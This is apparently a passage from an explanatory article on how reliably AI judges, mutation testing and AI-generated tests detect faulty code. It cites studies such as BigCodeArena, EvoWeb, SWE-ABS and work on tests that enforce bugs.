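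METR gives several reasons for caution. Each AI tool had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects better prompting would fix many of the problems, and does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The sample covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and 3 of its 12 projects. The maintainers may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which later models have since overtaken.

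The scores are also based on the assumption that the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. METR checked 31 failing changes for 27 tasks and found a valid one for only one task. That is fewer than one would expect from the audits of unfair tests, but 27 tasks are too few for a reliable estimate.

### AI judges with logs and screenshots

Zhuo and colleagues more directly compared AI judges' ratings with and without execution output. They took about 4,700 BigCodeArena conversations in which a visitor had voted on two AI models' answers, and asked 15 models to judge the same answers from either the code alone or the code with logs and screenshots. With three possible verdicts (either answer or a tie), random guessing would match the visitor's vote about a third of the time. The table shows how often six of the judges matched the visitors' votes.

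| Judge | Code only | With execution output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.9% | 62.2% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Agreement rose for 13 of the 15 judges. Some of the largest gains were on requests for diagrams, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement rose from 52.3% to 71.1%. One would expect a screenshot to help most with diagrams, because they are hard to picture from the code that draws them.

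The two InternVL3 models were the exceptions. With execution output, the larger one's agreement fell from 60.0% to 42.9% on web design but rose from 50.7% to 54.5% on problem-solving tasks, which tend to produce text, so the screenshots were probably more of a problem for it than the logs. Output helps only a judge that can interpret it, and a developer who adds screenshots to the input should check that the judge's verdicts improve.

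### Why agreement with voters is not correctness

BigCodeArena's visitors could use the running program, but the screenshot given to an AI judge showed only how it looked at the start. This may partly explain why the best AI judge agreed with the visitors' votes only 66.2% of the time. When two experienced programmers ran the code and voted on 470 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the original votes in 80.4% and 86.0% of cases, and with each other in 83.2%.

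The votes are weak evidence of correctness, partly because most visitors did not test for long. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which visitors used a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In 30 seconds, a person can see that a page loads and try a few buttons, but is unlikely to find a fault that takes several steps to reach. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues spent more than nine minutes per program and still approved many incorrect programs.

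Suppose two models each write a to-do app. One app saves tasks properly, and the other looks better but loses every task when the page reloads. A visitor who never reloads the page votes for the better-looking app. A judge that has read only the code might notice that this app doesn't save tasks and choose the other. If a screenshot then persuades the judge to switch, its verdict gets worse even though it now matches the visitor's vote.

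Zhuo and colleagues also combined votes for "tie" with votes for "both are bad". A judge that answers "tie" therefore gets full credit whether both programs work or neither does.

The results show that execution output brings most judges' preferences closer to those of people who used the program, but not how many more faults the judges found.

### Judges that operate the program

Some newer AI judges can use a program instead of looking at a screenshot of it. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI coding agents extend 32 web applications over a series of 320 requests. After each request, a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opens the application in a browser and runs prepared tests by clicking and typing. For each test, it reports whether it saw the expected result fully, partly or not at all.

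The researchers checked 300 of these test runs by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 87.7% of them. In 261 cases, the judge's screenshots and recorded actions were enough for a person to decide, and agreement was 95.0%. In the other 39, a person had to open the application, and agreement fell to 38.5%. This shows that even a confident verdict deserves little trust when the evidence the judge collected doesn't settle the question. Those 39 were the hardest cases by definition, though, so the low figure doesn't mean that such judges usually fail when a test requires interaction.

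If the human labels are correct, the judge gave a full pass to 204 of 212 successful runs (96%) and 7 of 62 failed ones (11%). By Bayes' rule, a full pass multiplies the odds that a run succeeded by about 8.5. This is much stronger evidence than a pass from either imaginary suite in the earlier example, where the figures were about 3.2 and 1.6. But each of the judge's verdicts covers only one test, and an application can pass all its prepared tests and still fail at something else.

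The EvoWeb judge's 87.7% isn't comparable with the 60-odd per cent in BigCodeArena. The EvoWeb judge had a narrow question and a written description of the right result, so it did not have to infer what the application should do. The BigCodeArena judges had to compare how well two whole programs met a short request.

A judge that clicks and types also leaves some features untested. Nukrai and colleagues excluded tests that involved dragging, hovering or keyboard navigation because their judge could not perform these actions. The judge would therefore miss a broken drag-and-drop feature in a calendar, even though a person would quickly discover it.

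The choice of judge also affects the scores. Regrading the same runs from eight coding models with the strictest alternative judge lowered the average grade from 0.579 to 0.457. Each alternative judge reversed the order of only two or three pairs of models, so the ranking was more dependable than the grades.

### Judges that only read the code

Running code from many projects takes a lot of setup, since each needs its own software environment. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that avoids this setup by not running any code. An AI agent reads the project as it stood before the change and writes a checklist of requirements, each weighted by importance. Another model then reads the proposed change and marks each requirement as met or unmet. The score is the weighted share of requirements met,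 from 0 to 1.

The team tried this method on 7,291 patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. When one patch for a task passed the tests and another failed them, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time. That is useful agreement for a method that costs about half a cent per patch once the checklist exists, but running the code once would have prevented some of its mistakes.

One task was to change Django's default permissions for uploaded files. Twelve patches made the same effective change to one line of settings. Four of them changed nothing else, yet the judge scored three of these 0.76 and the other 0.24. The four patches behave identically, so running them would have given no reason to score them differently.

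Another patch, for the astronomy library Astropy, scored 0.943 even though a stray, wrongly indented line stopped Python from loading the file. The judge had approved the requested improvements elsewhere in the patch, and the checklist did not require the code to load. A basic syntax check would have caught the error without a full software environment.

Reading the code sometimes revealed problems that the tests had missed. One Django patch was supposed to stop a model's default sort order from affecting how the database grouped its results. It passed all the designated tests, but it also removed the effect of sort orders that a programmer had explicitly requested. The checklist required the patch to preserve that effect, and the judge marked the requirement as unmet. The patch's total score of 0.083 was still too harsh, because the judge had also marked it down for things it did correctly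 and for not copying the official fix.

The method also avoided a false failure on the Django date-field bug described earlier, where the tests required the text "0-0-0". The judge gave full marks to nine patches that the tests had rejected but that handled the crash in another reasonable way.

A rater who both reads and runs the code can therefore catch more than a rater who does only one. Gerek and colleagues did not test a judge that also saw execution output, so their study can't show how much that output would have improved the scores.

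### When the judge and the tests make the same mistake

Adding a judge to a test suite helps only if the judge catches faults that the tests miss. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes a case where it did not. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to small Python tasks in batches of eight. Each solution's score was the average of the share of visible tests it passed and a rating from a judge based on Claude Opus 4.8. The two highest-scoring solutions became the starting point for the next batch, and the process ran for twelve rounds. Held-out tests, which did not affect selection, measured whether the solutions were correct.

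One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. For example, 1–2 and 2–3 should become 1–3. The winning solution decided whether to merge two intervals with this condition:

```python
current_start <= last_end + 1
```

The `+ 1` wrongly makes the program merge 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4, although there is a gap between them. The visible tests included no pair with a small gap. They did include 1–2 and 2–3, which the program merges correctly with or without the `+ 1`. The judge gave the solution a perfect rating and wrote that the faulty condition "correctly handles touching intervals", citing 1–2 and 3–4 as an example.

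In one run, 90 of the 96 solutions had a combined score of at least 0.8 despite failing the held-out tests, and in a second run, 93 of 96 did. Every solution passed all the visible tests, which gave it a score of 0.5, so a rating of 0.6 from the judge was enough to reach 0.8.

Gozel's case shows that a judge's approval adds little evidence to a passing test result when the judge and the test suite miss the same kind of error. A rater who treated the two as independent evidence would be far too confident. There is no evidence that the passes influenced the judge's rating, because Gozel does not say that the judge saw the test results.

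Showing the judge the program's output would probably not have helped either. Execution output can correct a mistaken belief about what a program does, but the judge had already worked out that the program would merge 1–2 and 3–4. Its mistake was thinking that the task required this.

Gozel then had the judge write its own solution before seeing any others, and accept only those that matched it. The judge's solution serves as a pseudo-oracle, and any pseudo-oracle can be wrong. On the interval task, the number of wrong solutions with high scores fell to 0 of 96 in both runs. On another task, reading durations from text, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the number rose from 37 and 41 in the two original runs to 50 and 75.

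A more capable judge was not always more reliable. When Gozel asked the judges to solve the interval task, Opus 4.8 succeeded in one of three attempts, while the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three. Haiku 4.5 was also much harder to mislead as a judge. When it judged a run on the interval task, only 4 of the 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 despite failing the held-out tests.

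The experiment covered only four small tasks, and on two of them the model wrote correct code from the start. All the judges came from one company, and Gozel is founding a business that assesses automated evaluators. Still, the check on the judges is easy to copy. Having a judge attempt all four tasks three times cost about 15 pence for Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for Haiku 4.5, although somebody first had to write tests that the judge had not seen.

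## Mutation testing as a measure of a test suite

OpenAI's CriticGPT study tested code reviewers by inserting bugs into working code and counting how many the reviewers caught. A tester can measure a test suite the same way. The result bears directly on the first premise because it shows how often the tests detect faulty code, while coverage shows only that the code ran.

### How the method works

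DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) set out the reasoning behind mutation testing in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. In its usual form, the method has five steps:

1. Start with a program that passes its test suite.
2. Make copies of the program, each with one small change, such as `<` in place of `<=`, a different number or a deleted statement. Each copy is a mutant.
3. Run the suite on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has caught the mutant (testers often say "killed"). If every test passes, the mutant has survived.
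4. Examine the survivors and set aside any equivalent mutants. These behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test could catch them.
5. Divide the number of mutants caught by the number that remain.

If a tool makes *M* mutants, *E* of them are equivalent and the suite catches *K*, then

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{K}{M - E}.$$

The fourth step is hard to automate. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that recognising equivalent mutants is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case. People therefore have to judge many of the surviving mutants themselves.

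Mutants contain only tiny faults, whereas real programs can be wrong in many ways, so the method relies on two assumptions. The first is that programmers are competent. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assume in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs* that a programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either right or "close" to right. The second assumption, called the coupling effect, is that tests which catch simple errors will, in many cases, also catch much more complex ones.

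Both assumptions can fail. If a person or an AI model misreads the request and solves the wrong problem, the code may not be close to correct.

### Mutating the leap-year function

The correct leap-year function returns `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`. The table shows five mutants of this function and the first test that catches each one when a tester starts with the years 2023 and 2024, then adds 1900 and 2000.

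| Change to the correct function | First test that catches it |
|---|---|
| Replace the first `==` with `!=` | 2023 |
| Replace `and` with `or` | 2023 |
| Drop the century exception, leaving only `year % 4 == 0` | 1900 |
| Drop the 400-year exception, so that no century year is a leap year | 2000 |
| Replace the first `==` with `<=` | None |

The last mutant is equivalent, because in Python the remainder after dividing a whole number by 4 is never negative. The original two tests catch two of the remaining four mutants, for a score of 50%. Adding a test for 1900 raises the score to 75%, and adding one for 2000 raises it to 100%.

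The surviving mutants are more informative than the score because they show the flaw in the suite, which is that no test would fail if either exception were missing. The 50% score depends on which changes the tool makes. Without the two easy mutants at the top of the table, the same suite would have scored zero.

A rater usually has the candidate's code, though, and may not have a correct version. Suppose the rater mutates the faulty candidate, which returns `year % 4 == 0`. Replacing `==` with `!=` or returning True for every year makes the 2023 test fail, and returning False for every year makes the 2024 test fail. The suite catches all three mutants and scores 100%, even though the candidate is wrong about 1900.

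More mutants would not help much. A tool that changes numbers might turn the 4 into a 2 or an 8, and both mutants would survive. Adding tests for 2022 and 2028 would catch them and bring the score back to 100%, but the century fault would still go undetected. The candidate has no code for century years, so the tool has nothing to mutate there. Coverage misses faults of omission for the same reason.

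Mutating a faulty candidate can still expose some faults. In the earlier delivery example, the code checked `total > 50` when the shop offered free delivery on orders of £50 or more. Changing `>` to `>=` produces a mutant that survives the tests on £20 and £80. To tell the mutant from the original, the tester has to try an order of exactly £50, and looking up the right answer for that order shows that the original code is wrong. A small change could draw attention to the rule here because the code already contained it in a slightly wrong form.

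To find a missing rule, a rater needs something that contains the rule. The rater can mutate a reference solution to produce versions without the rule, or use a few plausible wrong solutions written by someone who has read the request and thought about likely mistakes. A rater comparing two candidates can also treat each as a rough mutant of the other. If both pass every test but give different answers for 1900, the suite has missed a fault in one of them.

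### Mutants and real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested the coupling effect in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposes it. If mutants resemble real faults, the suite with that test should catch more mutants.

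It did for 262 of the 357 faults (73%). Of the other 95, the researchers judged that tools could imitate 32 by making stronger or new kinds of change, such as swapping two arguments. They found no suitable kind of change for the remaining 63, most of which involved an incorrect algorithm that the developers had to modify or rewrite. In one subtler case, a line tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. The product of two extremely small nonzero numbers can round to zero.

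The link existed but was weak. When the fault-exposing test covered no new statements, it caught only about two extra mutants on average. The study used about 230,000 mutants, or some 640 per fault, so adding this test would typically have raised the mutation score by about a third of a percentage point. Two suites with nearly identical scores can therefore differ in whether they detect the real fault.

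In a second experiment, Just and colleagues used automatically generated test suites. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. In four of the five programs, mutation scores also predicted fault detection better than statement coverage did.

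That study did not control for the number of tests, so larger suites could account for part of the link, as in the coverage studies. Papadakis and colleagues checked this on Java and C programs by drawing 10,000 random suites at each of several sizes. Across suites of different sizes, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

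High mutation scores were still associated with better fault detection. Papadakis and colleagues compared suites of the same size, testing the tenth with the highest mutation scores against suites in general. The top suites were significantly more likely to catch the fault for 138 of 231 Java faults and 59 of 68 C faults. The average improvement was 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C.

According to the researchers, this happens because most mutants are unrelated to any given fault. For half of the real faults, at least one mutant was caught by almost exactly the same tests as the fault. But only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like a given fault. The mutation score averages over all mutants, so the few relevant ones hardly affect it.

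Chen, Gopinath and colleagues objected to holding suite size fixed in coverage studies, and their objection applies here too. The low correlations are a good reason not to rank suites by small differences in mutation score, but a weaker reason to ignore what the surviving mutants show.

### Scores for AI-written tests

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on tests written by AI models, in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* They gave 11 models the code of 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug. They ran some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 13 set-ups, and collected more than 100,000 tests.

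When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, the set-ups with higher average mutation scores also caught more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Holding the number of tests constant lowered the correlation only slightly. Among suites from the same model, however, the correlation was weak. The score was therefore useful for choosing which model should write tests, but not for telling a good suite from a bad one by the same model. The comparison between models uses only 13 data points, and newer models have since replaced those in the study.

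Zhao and colleagues also gave the models the buggy code, which is closer to a rater's situation. They did not calculate mutation scores for the suites the models wrote from it, because the method starts from a suite that passes. A test that exposes the bug fails on the buggy code, so the tester would have to discard it before making any mutants. In the leap-year example, the tester would discard the test on 1900.

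Mutation scores can distinguish between test suites with similar coverage. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most of the AI-written suites that ran had line coverage close to 100%, but their mutation scores varied, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.11. Suites with more tests tended to have slightly lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.31), perhaps because models write more tests for code that is harder to test. A long list of passing tests is therefore not a reliable sign of a demanding suite.

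### Practice at Google and Meta

Testers knew of mutation testing for decades before large companies could use it, because the tools could not handle very large programs. Google's *Long Term Effects of Mutation Testing* analyses about 15 million mutants to find out whether showing them to developers improves testing. It suggests that developers who used the method wrote more tests, and that fewer mutants survived in their code over time.

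The Google researchers also studied serious bugs that developers had already fixed. They concluded that mutation testing would have reported a surviving mutant if it had been in use when the faulty changes were made, and that this report could have prevented the bug. As with the £50 order, mutating the faulty code leads a developer to the right test. The developer still has to notice, when writing that test, that the code's current answer is wrong.

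Industrial users don't aim for a perfect score. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* measures the burden of unproductive mutants and concludes that catching every mutant is "neither practical nor desirable". For instance, changing the wording of a log message makes a mutant that isn't equivalent, but a test that required the exact wording would be a nuisance and overly strict, rejecting correct code that worded the message differently.

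More recent work uses language models to make the mutants. A model can read the code and insert a mistake that a programmer might make, instead of swapping symbols by rule. Harman and colleagues applied this idea at Meta in 2025, using mutants to guide a model in writing tests for particular faults.

### SWE-ABS

*SWE-ABS* applies the same approach to SWE-bench Verified, where every task comes with a reference solution. As mentioned earlier, this 2026 project's stricter tests lowered the benchmark's top score.

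In the first stage, GPT-5 reads the bug report, the reference solution and the existing tests, and writes new tests that cover as many unusual cases as it can. A separate program then traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests don't run some of those lines, GPT-5 writes more that do.

In the second stage, a model writes up to two wrong patches for each task. Each patch has to concern the reported bug, behave differently from the reference solution and still pass the original tests. If a wrong patch also passes the new tests from the first stage, the model writes another test to reject it.

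One task involved QDP, a case-insensitive file format in which the word "NO" marks a missing value. The reference solution accepts any capitalization. The model's mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it survived because the original tests used only the first two forms. A hurried programmer might well make this mistake, but a tool that just swaps symbols would be unlikely to produce it.

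The researchers ran the finished tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-scoring AI tools. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%). The researchers count 251 of the 500 tasks as strengthened, because the new tests rejected at least one patch for each. All 30 tools changed places in the ranking.

Mutants account for only part of this result. Most of it came from asking a capable model for more tests and showing it the reference solution, which strengthened 190 tasks. Extra tests for unexecuted lines brought the number to 198, and the mutant stage raised it to 251, so mutants added far more than coverage did.

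The same method strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro, on which the tools score much lower, so a benchmark can be hard for AI models and still have weak tests.

#### Safeguards for correct alternatives

Tests based on a reference solution may reject correct code that works differently. *SWE-ABS* has several safeguards against this. After writing the first tests, the model checks them for requirements that only the reference solution would meet, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens those requirements. The reference solution must still pass the loosened tests.

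Equivalent mutants, usually a nuisance, provide a further check on the tests. Three AI judges vote on whether each mutant behaves the same as the reference solution. If an equivalent mutant fails a test, the test must be too strict, and the model relaxes it. The researchers labelled 100 mutants by hand and agreed with the judges on 98.

After these automatic checks, the researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found that 53 still had tests tied to the reference solution. In one task, the bug to be fixed was that the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying a certain kind of data. The reference solution happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required every solution to do the same, though the bug report specified no such limit.

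The researchers corrected the tests for these 53 tasks, and the figures above include the corrections. Without those tasks, there are 206 strengthened tasks and 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the total.

Even after this inspection, some rejections are debatable. One Django task was to change how the program passes a database password to another tool. The new tests use a password stored as a number, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it to text. *SWE-ABS*'s summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords. Some raters would call this a missed edge case, and others would say the password should have been text.

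*SWE-ABS* counts every patch that fails the new tests as wrong, whereas the earlier PatchDiff estimate of 11.0% counted only definite errors. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 11.0% and the 19.8% in *SWE-ABS*, though the two studies also examined different patches. The 19.8% may be too high because some patches that fail the new tests may be correct, but the tests presumably also miss some wrong patches.

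### What a mutation score tells a rater

A mutation score is the share of planted faults (mutants) that a suite catches, so subtracting it from 1 gives a rough estimate of *f*, the chance that wrong code passes. A suite that catches 70% of mutants would have an *f* of about 0.30, like the stronger suite in the Bayes' rule example.

The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the mutants resemble the mistakes the rater should worry about. If 60% of the wrong programs that models write would pass the same suite, a pass is no stronger evidence than one from the weaker suite in that example. Symbol-swapping tools make many mutants that almost any test would catch, which makes a suite look stronger than it is. The mutants in *SWE-ABS* have the opposite bias because the model had to produce wrong patches that passed the original tests. Neither kind of mutant is a random sample of wrong code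 or closely resembles the output of a model trained to pass similar tests.

A low score on well-chosen mutants is easier to use because it shows that wrong code can pass, and each surviving mutant is an example. A rater who learns that a suite still passes when the 400-year leap-year exception is missing can test the candidate's code with the year 2000 or look for the exception in it. Either check takes a minute, and the rater doesn't need to know the score.

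### What it costs

The basic method runs the suite once for every mutant, so 500 mutants and a one-minute suite take more than eight hours on one computer. Tools save time by running only the tests that reach the changed line and stopping at the first failure. Mutation testing can still take too long. Papadakis and colleagues left 126 Java faults out of their main analysis because the experiment would have taken more than an hour per test suite.

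Someone also has to examine the surviving mutants, and researchers don't always finish this job. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) treats equivalent mutants exhaustively for only two of the four modules it studies, and reports its results under two conventions. Scores from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

For *SWE-ABS*, the whole process cost about $2.50 and took 18.5 minutes per task, or $1,250 for all 500 tasks. That is cheap for a benchmark that people will use thousands of times, but for a single rating the process may cost more than the rating itself, and most one-off requests have no reference solution to start from. A rater can instead write two or three plausible wrong versions by hand, as in the leap-year example, and check whether the tests catch them.

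### Wrong expected values

A mutant counts as caught whenever a test fails, whether or not the test is right. Suppose the leap-year suite contains the mistaken test from the first section, which expects False for the year 2000, and the candidate function passes it because it never treats a century year as a leap year.

Removing that candidate's check for century years produces a mutant that returns True for 2000, which is correct. The mistaken test fails on this mutant, so the suite gets credit for catching it. Without that test the mutant would have survived, so the test's wrong expected value has raised the mutation score.

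Running the suite on a correct reference solution would expose the mistake, but the right answer would then come from the reference solution, not the mutants. If the reference solution were based on the same misunderstanding, every test would pass and the mutation score could still be perfect.

Zhao and colleagues found a real example in Apache Commons Lang, a Java library with a method that should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even when the program stores them differently. The buggy version returned "false" for two copies of "abc" stored differently. A model wrote a test expecting "true" when given the correct code, but a test expecting "false" when given the buggy code. The second test would pass on the buggy code and fail on any mutant that happened to repair the comparison, so mutation testing would count the repair as a caught fault.

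## What generated tests add

Mutation testing can show which tests are missing, and programs and AI models can write those tests much faster than people can. Every test needs an input and a way to decide whether the result is right. A computer can produce a million inputs without any information about the task, but deciding the right result for each one is the test-oracle problem.

### Inputs and oracles

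Fuzzing tools feed a program random or damaged data and usually report only crashes and similar failures. The leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4 returns an answer for every whole number, so a fuzzer would never find its fault, no matter how many inputs it tried.

In property-based testing, a person writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. Metamorphic relations are rules of this kind that link several runs. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, so a tester might require `is_leap(y)` to equal `is_leap(y + 400)`. The faulty function satisfies this rule because adding 400 never changes whether 4 divides the year. A rule that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years would expose the fault on the first input, because the function labels 100 of them leap years.

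Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for inputs where their outputs differ. Running the faulty and correct leap-year functions on every year from 1890 to 1910 produces one difference, at 1900. To find out which function is wrong, the tester then has to look up the answer for only that year. PatchDiff used this method to compare AI-written patches with the developers' own.

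EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, searches for inputs that run more of the code, then uses what the code returns as the expected result. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) point out in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* that this assumes the code is already correct.

An AI model can write both a test's input and its expected result. It may take the expected result from the request, the code in its prompt, or similar programs in its training data.

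| Method | Oracle | Effect on the "divisible by 4" function |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | The program must not crash | Misses the fault |
| Property-based testing | A rule that a person wrote | Depends on the rule |
| Differential testing | A second program | Finds 1900 if the second program gets it right |
| EvoSuite and similar tools | The code's own results | Treats True for 1900 as correct |
| AI-written tests | The model's expectation | Depends on where the expectation comes from |

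### Two opposite tests for 1900

Suppose an AI model receives only the faulty function, `return year % 4 == 0`, and a request to write tests for it. The model works out that 4 divides 1900 and writes:

```python
assert is_leap(1900) == True
```

Another model receives only the original request, for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. It has no code to consult, so it applies the calendar rule and writes:

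```python
assert is_leap(1900) == False
```

The two models' tests use the same input and differ only in the expected result. The faulty function passes only the test written from the code, and the correct function passes only the test written from the task.

Many test generators then make matters worse by discarding or rewriting every test that fails. Such a tool would keep the wrong test and delete the right one. The final result is also no evidence of correctness, because any program, right or wrong, passes a suite once the tests it failed are removed. In the notation of Bayes' rule, *s* and *f* are both 1, so "12 of 12 passed" should not change the rater's belief. The suite can still help the project later by showing when a change to the code alters its behaviour.

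### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

Researchers can measure this problem by running each generated test on a faulty program and on a corrected version. A test that fails only on the faulty program reveals the fault, while one that passes only on the faulty program enforces it, because that test will fail once someone fixes the code. The remaining tests give the same result on both versions.

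Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis asked four models whether given assertions about Java code were correct. When shown the whole class, GPT-4o-mini recognised 60% of the correct assertions if the code was right, but only 47% if it contained a planted fault. The other three models also did worse with faulty code. In a related experiment, replacing descriptive names in the tests with names like `test0` and `var0` lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, so the models evidently inferred some of the intended behaviour from names.

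Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, studied the effect of filtering by giving three tools 287 faulty programs that students had written for four Python exercises. GitHub Copilot, which did not run its tests, wrote suites that revealed the fault for 194 of the programs and enforced it for 12. CoverAgent and CoverUp kept only passing tests and discarded 470 and 400 results, respectively, that would have revealed a fault. Of the suites they kept, 59.6% and 68.1% passed on the faulty program but failed on the correct one.

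Mathews and Nagappan also tried the two filtering tools on a real bug in SymPy, whose Morse code table had the wrong entry for the digit 1 for more than three years. Both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

Newer models have the same weakness as the older ones in those studies. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty AI-written solutions to short Python tasks and asked five models to write tests for them. When a model saw only the task, its tests caught 25% of the faulty programs. When the faulty code was already in the conversation, as it would be if the same assistant had just written it, the tests caught about 14%. Showing a model both the task and the code improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points over showing it the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own work did not bring detection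 up to the task-only rate.

The tests written from the task were better because they were more likely to specify the right result when they triggered the fault, not because they had better inputs. In many cases they triggered the fault less often than the other tests did. Coverage was similar with and without the code. Writing more tests did not compensate, as Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when prompted to check its work, compared with 4,374 from the task alone, and still caught fewer faults.

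In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found a similar effect with real bugs in 318 Java methods. They gave 11 models either the buggy or the fixed version of a method, and tried two remedies for the buggy version.

| What the model saw | Tests that enforced the bug | Tests that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
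| Buggy code and a description the model wrote from it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| That description alone | 2.69% | 4.50% |

Most of the other tests gave the same result on both versions. Among those that gave different results, about 57% asserted the buggy result when the model had been shown the buggy code, compared with 5% when it had been shown the fixed code. The fixed code isn't available at the time of testing, but the last row shows a partial remedy. The model first describes what the method should do, then writes tests from that description without the code. This raised the average number of methods with at least one bug-revealing test from 45 to 73. The description can still include the bug, and about 38% of the tests that gave different results on the two versions asserted the wrong one.

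More capable models were not safer, because those that wrote the most bug-revealing tests when given fixed code also tended to write the most bug-enforcing tests when given buggy code.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests had missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version and had up to six rounds to make it pass. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests enforced the fault and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The tests that revealed a fault were ones the model had failed to make pass within six rounds, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them.

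Charoosaei and colleagues then followed the enforcing tests through later changes to the projects, and between 83% and 91% still enforced their fault at the end. Tests that expected an error were especially common, at 37% to 57% of the enforcing tests. In one SciPy example, the planted fault made an ordinary call raise an error, and the generated test required that error. The study used small artificial faults and one inexpensive model, so the exact rates may not carry over to real faults or stronger models.

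### Tests that follow memory instead of the code

When AI models write tests, they don't always take the expected results from the code they are given. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) made small changes to existing programs and asked eight models to write tests for the altered versions. Of 119,163 tests, 23,977 failed on the altered program, and more than 99% of those passed on the original, which the model had not seen in that session. In one case, the original program counted distinct strings, and the change made it skip the last one. GPT-5.2's test supplied ten different strings and expected 10, but the altered program returned 9.

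Haroon and colleagues treat such tests as mistakes because they asked for tests of the code as it stood, but a rater looking for bugs might want them. If the altered program were a faulty attempt at counting all the strings, the test expecting 10 would reveal the fault. Tests based on the usual behaviour also cause false failures when the request departs from it. For a function that has to reproduce Excel's dates, a model might write a test based on the fact that 1900 was not a leap year, and correct code would fail it because Excel treats 1900 as one.

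The study also made the model more likely to rely on memory, because it used only programs for which the model had already written a fully passing suite. Even so, about 80% of the tests passed on the altered versions, so the model did not always rely on memory.

### What coding agents' tests check

Many generated tests have little or no oracle to get wrong. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 test patches that five AI coding agents had submitted to 2,807 open-source projects. Each patch consisted of all the changes an agent made to one test file in one submission. The researchers counted a patch as weak if the added lines contained no recognisable assertion, or if the only assertions did one of the following:

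- check that a result exists
- test a true-or-false condition without comparing a value
- confirm that the code called a certain function
- match a saved snapshot of the output

By this definition, 80.2% of the patches were weak, but that figure probably understates the quality of the finished tests. If an agent adds an input to an existing test without changing its assertion, the patch contains no assertion even though the test does. New files avoid this problem because the patch is the whole file. Among new files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The overall figure is poor evidence about current agents because the data end in July 2025 and Codex accounted for 65% of the submissions.

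The categories describe a check's form, not its correctness. The line `assert not is_leap(1900)` would count as weak because it compares no value, even though it catches the leap-year fault. `assert is_leap(1900) == True` would count as strong but passes only if the code has the fault. Still, a rater who sees a long list of passing tests has good reason to open one and look for an assertion.

### Filtering by agreement

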